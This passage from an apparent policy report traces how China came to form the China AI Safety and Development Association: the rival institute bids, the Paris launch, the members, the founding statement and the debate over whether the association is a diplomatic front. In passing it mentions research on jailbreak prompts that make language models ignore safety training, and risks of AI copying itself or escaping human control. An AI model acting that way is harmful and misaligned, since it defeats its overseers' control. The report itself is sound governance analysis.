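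The plenum's decision did not commit anyone to founding an institute, but its call for supervision went beyond what the scientists are reported to have asked for. Supervision requires the power to stop a company, which the British and American institutes never had. China's Cyberspace Administration, which reviews generative AI services before they reach the public, already had that power. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that if anyone in China blocked a model because it could copy itself or help make a bioweapon, it would probably be this regulator. The government could therefore pursue the plenum's goal by giving the regulator better tests and wider duties, without creating an institute.

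In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* says the framework discusses frontier risks at some length. TC260 has revised it every year since, most recently under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. The principles that follow the preface call promoting AI innovation the foremost task.

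CnAISDA was a different kind of body from the one the plenum had described. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The plenum probably helped the advocates mainly by giving them political cover. Some observers took its decision as a sign that the top leadership might consider frontier safety a priority, and rumours of a national institute spread over the following months. According to Singer and colleagues, the institute's structure, leadership and membership all appeared to be in dispute.

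### The rival bids

By then, at least three new bodies could claim the role of China's national AI safety institute, and Zeng Yi was involved in two of them.

| | Chinese AI Safety Network | Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | Beijing-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| Sponsors | None named | A centre within Shanghai AI Laboratory and a local security-certification centre, with support from two municipal agencies | Several bodies jointly; the city's economy and information technology bureau supervises it |
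| Leader | Apparently Zeng Yi | None documented | Zeng Yi |
| Number of staff | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Declared funding | None documented | None documented | None documented |

Zeng announced the Chinese AI Safety Network on X on 19 June 2024 and called it "complementary" to the foreign institutes. He presented it again at Concordia AI's forum in July. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives several reasons to doubt that it was a centre of activity in China. Its website existed only in English, named no leaders and linked to work that the listed members had already done. The network also lacked close ties to the government, which an AI safety institute needs almost by definition. It was a weak bid for national status, but it publicized the idea of a network three months before the name of the eventual national body appeared.

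Shanghai's bid had more official backing. At the July forum Zhuang Mudi, deputy secretary-general of the city government, said Shanghai was committed to a leading role in AI safety and governance, and mentioned testing large models and supporting researchers. The Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory first appeared at the closing ceremony of the same conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Governance Research Center and the Shanghai Center for Information Security Measurement and Certification founded it, with support from the city's economy and information technology bureau and the local branch of the internet regulator.

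The new laboratory aimed to study safety standards, develop technical tools for governance, promote collaboration and serve the AI industry. The partnership made sense because one founder already studied AI governance and the other certified information security. But work under the laboratory's own name is hard to find, whether from 2026 or earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a good deal on safety, and the smaller laboratory may have contributed to some of it, but outsiders cannot tell without separate accounts or a staff list.

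Shanghai also had a claim through Yao, who heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute alongside his posts in Beijing. He kept promoting the city after the question of a national institute was settled. In 2025 he said it could become one of the world's most important hubs for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

Beijing-AISI is the best documented of the candidates. The 2024 study dates its founding to September of that year, but Elmgren and Guest later wrote that Zeng had led it since the middle of the year. The dates may differ because preparations began before the founding. The abbreviation was part of its bid to be the national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name translates more directly as a "laboratory", but its English website shortened the name to "Beijing-AISI", using the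 initials by which the foreign institutes were known. In October 2024 it hosted the British institute for a meeting, the sort of contact a national counterpart would expect to have.

The institute's partners include five research institutions, among them Peking University, Tsinghua and CAICT, and several companies, including the AI security firm RealAI, according to Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University, which is itself a partner. A slide at the launch named Yang Yaodong, a leading alignment researcher at Peking University, as one of the institute's "core research forces". The institute may be smaller than these lists suggest, because a partner may contribute a whole team or only its name.

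On its own page, Beijing-AISI describes plans for a system to evaluate the ethics and safety of AI, and for "Safe AI Foundational Models". By 2025 it had also produced research papers, mostly about prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training and about defences against them. Two of the papers appeared at major international conferences. Singer and colleagues add that Beijing-AISI appears to evaluate Chinese models.

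Its other documented work is institution-building and diplomacy. The city has gathered several organisations into what it calls a Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance. One member is a laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* says the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor, leads the laboratory with two universities. Zeng also directs the laboratory, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.

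In late 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum based in China, on a global framework for AI safety centred on the United Nations. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list five writers under the joint heading of Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the superalignment laboratory. This is the closest available figure for the institute's staff, but it is a poor one because the heading does not separate the three employers and the institute may have staff who did not write the report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also inaugurated an international research network on AI development and governance that year. Liu Chao Lab's notice of the event calls Zeng's institute the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance", which may be a new name or only a new translation. Comparable evidence for 2026 is lacking, but this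 does not prove that the institute was inactive.

Neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival was on the list of eight member institutions that CnAISDA published, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The list did include their parent organisations, the Institute of Automation for Zeng's Beijing-AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory for its rival, along with Yao's Qi Zhi Institute. Both cities were therefore represented, without either one's institute being promoted over the other's. The arrangement was still in place at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

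### A slide at the United Nations

The first public sign of the national body came in September 2024, when Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations. One of his slides described a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to an AI safety institute. It was unclear from the slide who belonged to the network, who had approved it and whether it existed yet.

This wording is an exact translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later, which puts "development" before "safety" and has "network" where the English name has "association". Someone had therefore chosen the name by September, and had probably also decided on a coalition instead of a new agency. France and India did not announce their own multi-institution bodies until January 2025, so China can't have taken the design from them. A wish to avoid choosing between Beijing and Shanghai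 is a better explanation for the design.

It is unclear whether Zeng was reporting a government plan or advertising a proposal that he hoped the government would adopt. A website using the same Chinese name appeared in September 2024, with no people or organisations attached to it. But according to DigiChina, policy experts in Beijing were still saying in late October and early November that nobody had announced China's counterpart.

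Showing the slide at the United Nations fits both Zeng's views and his government's. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, Zeng (2024) argued the same month for a global framework that would work mainly through the UN and prepare for "potential catastrophic or existential risks". In July he had suggested that the UN set up a central AI office on the European model. He saw a national network as an addition to the UN route. The institutes' own group was smaller and led by Western governments, and joining it was a more delicate step for the Chinese government than speaking at the UN.

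### The empty seat in San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member and, according to Elmgren and Guest, had not been invited. In September the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said that officials were still working out which scientists might come. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the meetings.

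DigiChina suggests that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason China could not formally join. This is doubtful, because Kenya and Australia had no institute in November 2024 either, and both became founding members. Refusing to sign the Seoul statement wasn't disqualifying in itself, since Kenya had not signed it. If Washington had wanted China to take part, it could have asked the science ministry or CAICT to send someone, just as the European Union sent its AI Office, a regulator.

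Politics was the more likely obstacle. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley. The two governments had held a dialogue on AI risk in May 2024, but there was little sign that closer cooperation would follow, and Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. A Chinese institute would have removed one excuse for leaving China out, but it could not have secured an invitation.

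### What an institute was supposed to add

The advocates reportedly argued that other countries' institutes were forming a network and that China needed its own institute to take part. Elmgren and Guest make the practical case at greater length, mostly from a foreign perspective.

A foreign institute that wanted to talk to China in 2024 had to work out which of many organisations mattered, and could spread its effort over several of dubious influence while neglecting the important one. A single body with an official mandate would solve that. It could also settle differences among Chinese ministries, companies and laboratories before a meeting, so that the Chinese representative spoke for more than one employer. It would presumably have a regular procedure for bringing questions to senior Party leaders, which would speed up decisions. Scientists worried about catastrophic risks may have found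 this last point the most attractive. People such as Xue and Yao already had access to officials, but it depended on their personal standing. An institute would preserve that access after they retired.

These benefits are real but smaller than they first appear. Elmgren and Guest concede that existing bodies could provide many of them for narrow technical topics, such as how to test whether a model helps amateurs build bioweapons. Those bodies couldn't make commitments on China's behalf, and a new institute could do so only if the government gave it that authority.

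Their argument also concerns China's dealings with foreigners. The domestic case, that an independent body should test the most capable Chinese models, predates the campaign and did not depend on it. CAICT made that case in a mid-2024 report that compared AI to a sword of Damocles and cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover to explain why China needed a system of evaluations. But CAICT already ran such tests, so a new national testing agency might compete with it.

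### Why it took so long

Rivalry over control is the obstacle with the best evidence, since the bids are on record. Elmgren and Guest suspected similar manoeuvring inside the party-state over where an institute would be housed, who would staff it and what it would be for. The foreign institutes differed so much that each contender could cite a precedent that suited it.

There were also several possible leaders. Elmgren and Guest thought Yao was the natural choice, but they also listed the heads of three state-backed laboratories: Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory. Huang and Gao had written together about the dangers of artificial general intelligence as early as 2021. But Gao's laboratory has close links to the Chinese military, which would have made him an awkward partner for foreign governments. Whoever was appointed, the other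 institutions would have seen the choice as a loss.

China may also have been reluctant to copy a Western model, though this is more of an inference. It wants to lead in AI governance, and founding an "AI safety institute" a year after Britain and the United States would have made it look like a follower. Elmgren and Guest give the example of Japan, whose institute has a logo that closely resembles the British one and an official name that spells out the English words in Japanese script. No Chinese official is on record as objecting on these grounds, but the name on Zeng's slide fits the theory. It avoids the word "institute" and puts "development" first, a theme that Chinese leaders pair with *anquan* in most of their statements about AI.

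Without an institute, China had a weaker claim to join the Western-led group, but founding one in order to join and then not being invited would have been humiliating. Waiting was safer for any official who would be held responsible for the decision. DigiChina reports that observers privately speculated about similar explanations in late 2024. Some blamed bureaucratic friction and the lack of a precedent for such a body, others the organisers' preference for "like-minded" partners, and others Chinese officials' fear of embarrassment. DigiChina concludes that the true explanation remains unclear.

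The explanations are compatible, and the February 2025 launch avoided most of the difficulties. Because the new body was a coalition, the government did not have to choose among competing institutions. The launch took place at a summit in Paris, alongside an event that China was already attending, so it did not depend on admission to the network. In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest had predicted something very similar. They thought a Chinese institute might "stitch together" existing bodies, and that it would have to satisfy powerful groups at home, look distinctively Chinese and add to the country's prestige.

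### How much the scientists caused

Singer and colleagues' title credits some of China's top AI thinkers with having "built their own AI safety institute". They are more careful in the text, where they call CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks but judge that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

The case for the scientists' influence rests partly on timing and on who was involved. They publicly took up the idea of an institute in June and July 2024, before any official did. In September, Zeng displayed the name that was eventually used. Yao and Xue were listed as speakers at the launch, and Fu Ying presented the new body in Paris and in an English-language article for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The new body also took on a subject that other governments were dropping.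 France and India did not mention losing control of advanced AI when they announced their counterparts in January 2025, while the Chinese founding statement includes a call for warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human existence. A foreign ministry that wanted only to take part in international discussions would have had little reason to insist on that. The most plausible source is the scientists, several of whom had signed similar language at IDAIS meetings.

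But the state had its own reasons to want representation, which predated the campaign. It sent a vice minister to Bletchley before anyone in China had proposed an institute. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of 2024, describes AI governance as a diplomatic priority for the top leaders. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January that human control over AI was a red line. China gathered more than thirty countries for a ministerial discussion in July, and Xi Jinping discussed digital governance at the G20 in November. A government this active would have noticed an international network forming without it, even if Yao had said nothing.

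The outcome does little to separate the two explanations, because both sides wanted the same thing. Yao and Zhang reportedly asked for an institute so that China could join the network, and China got a body for talking to other institutes. Their interests differed over domestic testing. Someone who believes that AI could eliminate humanity has good reason to want an independent body examining Chinese models, whereas a government seeking representation abroad can do without one. CnAISDA began with no sign of such a role. On the point where the scientists' fears called for more than diplomacy required, diplomacy seems to have set the limit. (Rivalry may have contributed here too, since CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory had testing programmes of their own to protect.)

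Most likely, the state's wish for a seat was necessary, and the scientists determined much of what China would say once it had one. They may also have brought the decision forward by showing officials that a respectable group was ready to fill the role at little cost. Calling them the cause would require stronger evidence, such as a proposal from Yao or Xue to a ministry and an instruction issued in response. Singer and colleagues report no such exchange, though their interviewees may know of one.

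## The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA's website, cnaisi.cn, was online before the association's public launch. DigiChina described the site on 6 February 2025 and found that the official list of events around the Paris AI Action Summit already called the association "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The association's founders presented it in person five days later.

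### The launch in Paris

Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University organised the launch, an official side event of the summit. More than 60 specialists took part and over 140,000 people watched online, according to the Tsinghua institute's own account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue chaired the event and linked the association to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 diplomatic programme. He said the association would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with AI safety institutes around the world.

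The speeches covered both AI safety and the promotion of AI. Max Tegmark wanted powerful systems to meet safety standards before deployment, as medicines and nuclear plants must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends mostly on the few countries that build it, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory at China's industry ministry, talked about AI in farming, business and health care. The theme of the day is uncertain. The hosts give it as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", while Singer and colleagues record the event's title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development".

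China had sent a far more senior delegation to Paris than to Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Party's 24-person Politburo, attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. As far as the public record shows, he did not endorse the association. Two months later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that CnAISDA claimed government backing but that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it.

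Some later accounts misdate the founding. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, puts it in June 2025. Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of the association that month, which may explain the mistake.

### Eight members and no named director

Concordia AI sorts the founding members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and think tanks attached to the government.

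| Member | Type | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Yao, Xue and Fu Ying; the association's address and telephone number; a large output of safety research |
| Peking University | University | Alignment researchers such as Yang Yaodong |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi; work on controlling AI more capable than people |
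| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | A yearly conference that attracts foreign scientists; some model evaluation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Its own models, and tests for severe risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Yao's base in Shanghai; research on dangerous decisions by AI agents |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Model testing, standards and contacts with companies |
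| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Research and administrative services for government and industry |

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant, because it had played only a small part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, so its role may be administrative. It may also represent the "development" in the association's name among members who mostly care about safety. CCID also does some work for the military industry, which could concern foreign partners.

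None of the eight bodies belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, which can keep a model off the Chinese market. Its standards committee, TC260, is absent, as is the national cybersecurity response centre that helps write its AI safety frameworks. The association therefore includes much of China's expertise on frontier risk but not the agency that could act on it.

Nobody appears to be in charge of the association. In February 2025 its website named ten experts without giving them roles, and DigiChina found no director. That October, AI Frontiers named Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei (徐葳), a colleague of Yao's at Tsinghua, among the association's leaders. It described Fu Ying as the main public spokesperson, although Singer and colleagues had found no mention of her on the website in June. When Yao opened a CnAISDA meeting in July 2026, I-AIIG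 listed his Tsinghua posts but no title in the association.

### The Chinese and English names

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" first, replaces "network" with "association", and drops "research".

Singer and colleagues think the change of order is deliberate, putting safety first for foreigners and development first at home, where official policy gives the two equal weight. "Association" may also have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which China did not belong. Both explanations are plausible, but the founders were not very consistent in their English wording. Fu Ying's newspaper article used "Network", and the hosts' account of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. The Chinese wording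 has stayed the same throughout, and some of the English variation may just be loose translation.

### The founding document

The bilingual Paris statement, as Singer and colleagues reprint it, contains six proposals:

1. A global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the main forum and AI safety institutes exchanging views on common risks. The world should know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
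2. Joint action against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Cooperation on the gravest risks. This includes scientific agreement on red lines, early warning about systems that could be catastrophic or threaten human existence, and more investment in safety technology.
4. More sharing of information on standards, regulation and research among scientific institutions, companies and governments.
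5. Technical cooperation through international research networks, expert panels on risk, and exchanges of tools.
6. Help for developing countries with infrastructure, training, and platforms for safety testing.

The first proposal goes furthest. To curb a dangerous model, somebody needs the power to stop its developer. If the model is open, so that anyone can download and run it, they have to act before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Chinese companies are among the world's leading developers of open models, and Fu Ying defended such models in her article on the launch. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. The founders do not explain how anyone could still curb a dangerous model if open models were widespread.

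The English text is firmer than the Chinese on existential risk. In English, the founders want to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose such a risk, while in Chinese they want to give early warning (预警) about these systems, with no mention of thresholds. A laboratory can test a model against a threshold, but a warning may not be based on any measurement. In the English version of the second proposal, the founders also condemn "the manipulation of public opinion" along with disinformation, while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information.

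In half a sentence of their third proposal, the founders "encourage countries to increase investment" in research on AI safety technologies. They give no share, sum or deadline, and they don't ask companies for anything. Yao and Xue had both signed calls for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, so the founders knew of the figure. But a document that had to suit eight institutions, two of them under a ministry, was unlikely to include it. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the organisers of the World AI Conference released that July, includes a similar call for more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety. Concordia AI's summary of the plan gives no amount for this investment.

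None of the founders' six proposals gives the association a task inside China, such as testing Chinese models, advising a Chinese regulator or reporting on Chinese developers.

### How the network operates

CnAISDA's members keep their own staff and budgets. They also work under their own names, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does when it tests models and CAICT does when it drafts standards. The association gives them a common name and a single point of contact for dealings abroad.

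CnAISDA organised the July 2026 meeting, for example, but three Tsinghua institutes hosted it with the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which isn't one of the eight founders. Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied the speakers, and I-AIIG published its own account of the evening on its website.

The Chinese policy newsletter Geopolitechs criticized this design soon after the launch. Its *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several of the side events, describes a loose network "without a secretariat or executive body" and questions what a list of institutions can achieve without an agenda, authority or resources. The writer suspected that the form reflected a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among the institutions, and a government that was undecided or content with things as they were.

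Singer and colleagues view the association more favourably. They expect its real effect to come through its members, whose experts gain political weight from belonging to a recognised national body. They also suggest that the Tsinghua figures could form a secretariat if the association ever creates one.

### Government backing and legal status

The first public confirmation from an official came on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng (霍福鹏) directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the NDRC, China's state planning agency. He said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

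Huo's remark shows that the government approves of the association, but its support could be anything from regular funding to simple permission.

The best evidence on CnAISDA's place in the bureaucracy comes from Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, an American guide to Chinese AI policy written after Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Sheehan writes that the association is not formally part of the government, but that people told him and others it is under the NDRC. Singer and colleagues had guessed the NDRC a year earlier, and Huo works there. This evidence is consistent, but none of it is an official document, and these accounts don't mention a charter, a legal registration or a founding order.

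A link to the NDRC would help the association because the NDRC has considerable power over funding and has reportedly coordinated AI policy across the ministries since 2023, though the leadership never announced this role. In March 2025, the NDRC's annual work report referred for the first time to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. But the NDRC's main job is promoting economic growth, and it leads the national plan for spreading AI through the economy. If it is the sponsor, the association depends on an agency that judges AI policy largely by how much it helps development.

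### Staff and money

In June 2025, Singer and two colleagues found that CnAISDA did not appear to have dedicated staff, research teams or a dedicated budget. Its website was only in English. In October, the three reported in AI Frontiers that the association still lacked staff, a budget and a Chinese-language site.

No later account reports a change. Sheehan could not tell whether the association had any power beyond its members' own. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* described it as a network that does not test or evaluate models, although several members do. I-AIIG's account of the meeting that July does not mention employees or funds.

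This is good evidence that CnAISDA has no large operation of its own, because a testing team of any size would have published results or advertised for engineers. It is weaker evidence that the association has no money. Someone paid for a day in Paris and two sets of events in Shanghai, and someone at Tsinghua presumably handles inquiries. Members may cover these costs and lend their staff, or the NDRC may contribute an undisclosed sum. In either case, other organizations employ the people who do the work.

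### Two summers in Shanghai

After Paris, CnAISDA did little in public for five months. Its first major activity was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the session where Huo spoke. No previous main forum or plenary at the conference had been explicitly about AI safety.

The speakers included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. The most important speech for domestic policy may have been by Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), the head of CAICT, who warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT tests models, drafts standards and advises the industry ministry, so Yu is better placed than most scientists to turn such a warning into a requirement. CnAISDA also held panels with foreign experts on subjects including risks from AI agents and technical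 ways to verify international agreements. AI Frontiers suggested that many people in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time.

Chinese companies also renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the plenary. An industry alliance close to CAICT had gathered the original 17 signatories in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed, so the association's role was to provide a venue and lend its name. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The companies now also promise to take part in international dialogue on safety, which fits the association's own purpose.

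The next well-documented event was a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held almost a year later, on 18 July 2026, during that year's World AI Conference. Its more than 70 participants included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

Yao opened the meeting by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He reported progress at Tsinghua on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia, of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models usually grade how developed an organisation's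 procedures are, from improvised to systematic, and do not measure how dangerous its products are. A company could therefore score well and still release a hazardous model, but countries can agree more easily on a grade for procedures than on access to each other's systems.

The evening was more technical than the Paris launch and dealt with work the members had done. At the end of its account, I-AIIG promised that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", and listed this ahead of its work on standards and international dialogue. In 2025 its founders had described its job mainly as representing China. The new wording could mean that CnAISDA's role in research is growing, or it could simply be a way to claim credit for what Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Seventeen months after the launch, participants were also still discussing the "positioning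 and role" of AI safety research institutions.

### Dealings with foreign governments

CnAISDA has not brought China into the international network of safety institutes. DigiChina had thought the new body might make membership possible, but expected that opposition would continue.

In March 2025 the United States also made one member, BAAI, harder for Americans to deal with by adding it to the Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers predicted that it would discourage technical exchanges because it is unclear what counts as a transfer. Other governments have had more contact with Chinese institutions. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations. Singer and colleagues describe both as dealings with individual institutions, which did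 not require an association.

The talks between China and the United States would be a more important opening. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, the first since a single official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan suggests a Chinese delegation made up of government departments, with the Cyberspace Administration covering testing and standards and the NDRC covering overall AI policy. He discusses CnAISDA in a few sentences and a footnote.

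Asia Society sees a larger potential role for CnAISDA. It argues that any agreement between the United States and China will need advice from technical bodies on both sides, and names CnAISDA and the American government's testing centre. It also sees a mismatch, because the American body is an agency and CnAISDA is a network. The talks might force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members and give that group more authority, which Asia Society would welcome. At the time, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

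So far there is no public sign that CnAISDA has taken part in the US-China talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI in September 2026 during economic and trade consultations. Further talks were due in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel for each side to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it. People close to the association comment on the talks from outside. Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, one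 of the hosts of the July meeting.

China has meanwhile set up a much more prominent body for AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and two months later Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi gave the keynote speech and the UN secretary-general attended.

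The prediction looks right about prestige but, so far, wrong about replacement. CnAISDA held its closed-door evening at the same conference, with guests from several countries that have safety institutes. The founding members named by Caixin Global, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, are all outside the institutes' network. An organisation of governments interested mainly in access to AI can't easily take over specialists' discussions of how to test for loss of control.

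### A diplomatic front?

Sheehan's account of the association's origins offers the sceptics their strongest support. He reports that foreign experts told China in 2024 that it would need a safety institute even to be considered for an invitation to the network's first meeting, and that Chinese officials did not want to be left out. On this account, the founders set up CnAISDA to get China into a meeting. That would explain why they launched it abroad, with an English website and a programme consisting entirely of international proposals.

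Domestic policy since then has given the sceptics more evidence. China has added many rules on advanced AI without any visible role for the association. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the official warnings about loss of control to frameworks issued under the Cyberspace Administration. In May 2026 the same regulator led joint guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for AI models, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Sheehan expects a new working group at TC260 to become central to how the party-state handles frontier risk. A government could have given these jobs to a national safety institute.

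A front could also do some harm. Foreign governments have limited time for China, and time spent with the association leaves less for the regulator. Sheehan describes this as a general problem in Chinese AI policy, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and those with power often have little experience of talking to outsiders or little wish to. CnAISDA has many eminent people in the first group. If foreigners mistake its statements for commitments, the Chinese government gets credit for caring about catastrophic risk without placing any new limits on the country's developers.

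### Or a first step?

The more hopeful view of the association rests on who joined it. Before 2025, Yao, Xue and Zeng warned about catastrophic risk as individuals, and a ministry could treat their warnings as professors' opinions. They now speak for a national body that an NDRC official has endorsed. According to Sheehan, scientists and policy experts who cared about safety had pushed the government to form an institute, so at least some of those involved wanted more than to be represented at meetings. For them, a body without staff could still be useful because it made the subject respectable and gave other institutions a reason to take part.

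The 2025 plenary is the best evidence for this. It was the first main session on AI safety at the conference, which the premier had opened. CnAISDA ran the session, and the head of CAICT used it to warn about weapons of mass destruction. Singer and colleagues also point to a Politburo study session in April 2025 and suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The study session's official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

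That last claim is weak, because the expert who briefed the Politburo in April was Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which isn't a member of the association. Zheng warned at the World AI Conference in July that AI which controls its own training could exceed human forecasts and control. Concern about frontier risk had evidently spread beyond CnAISDA, and the leadership could hear about it without the association's help.

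A loose coalition is also easy to start, and the government can strengthen it later if a serious incident or a foreign agreement creates the need. Some Chinese standards already let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, The Straits Times reports, and several CnAISDA members could do such work. But the government can also leave the coalition as it is indefinitely, and nearly two years after the launch nobody had reported any addition to its powers.

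The evidence up to December 2026 fits the sceptics' view of the organisation better, because almost all its documented work consists of meetings with foreigners or conferences at which foreigners were prominent. The hopeful view is more convincing about the members, some of whom have gained a larger platform. Any influence this gives them is hard to observe from outside, so the lack of proof doesn't mean they have none.

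### What would settle it

Some developments that look important would fit both views. CnAISDA could get a seat in the talks with the United States, but a diplomatic front would also represent China abroad. More conferences and statements about existential risk would also fit both.

Evidence of domestic work would favour the hopeful view. The clearest would be a Chinese rule that gives the association a duty, such as checking developers' tests for dangerous abilities before release. A published budget, a named director with full-time staff, or an evaluation of Chinese models under CnAISDA's own name would also count. Smaller signs might come first, such as a Chinese-language website or a regulator citing the association's advice when it changes a standard. The most telling evidence would be the government siding with the association after it criticised a powerful Chinese developer.

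The sceptics would have a stronger case if the Cyberspace Administration and the security ministries handled a serious AI incident in China without consulting CnAISDA. Their case would also be stronger if the government created a separate testing agency and left CnAISDA to receive visitors, or if CnAISDA went quiet once the new organisation in Shanghai was well established. Internal documents could overturn either view. If the NDRC's files showed that officials had asked CnAISDA for advice on a rule and then followed it, the English-only website would hardly matter.

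## Chinese state grants for AI safety research

CnAISDA has no known budget for paying researchers, so most of any Chinese government funding for AI safety research must come through the channels that fund other science: the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), large national programmes, and local governments.

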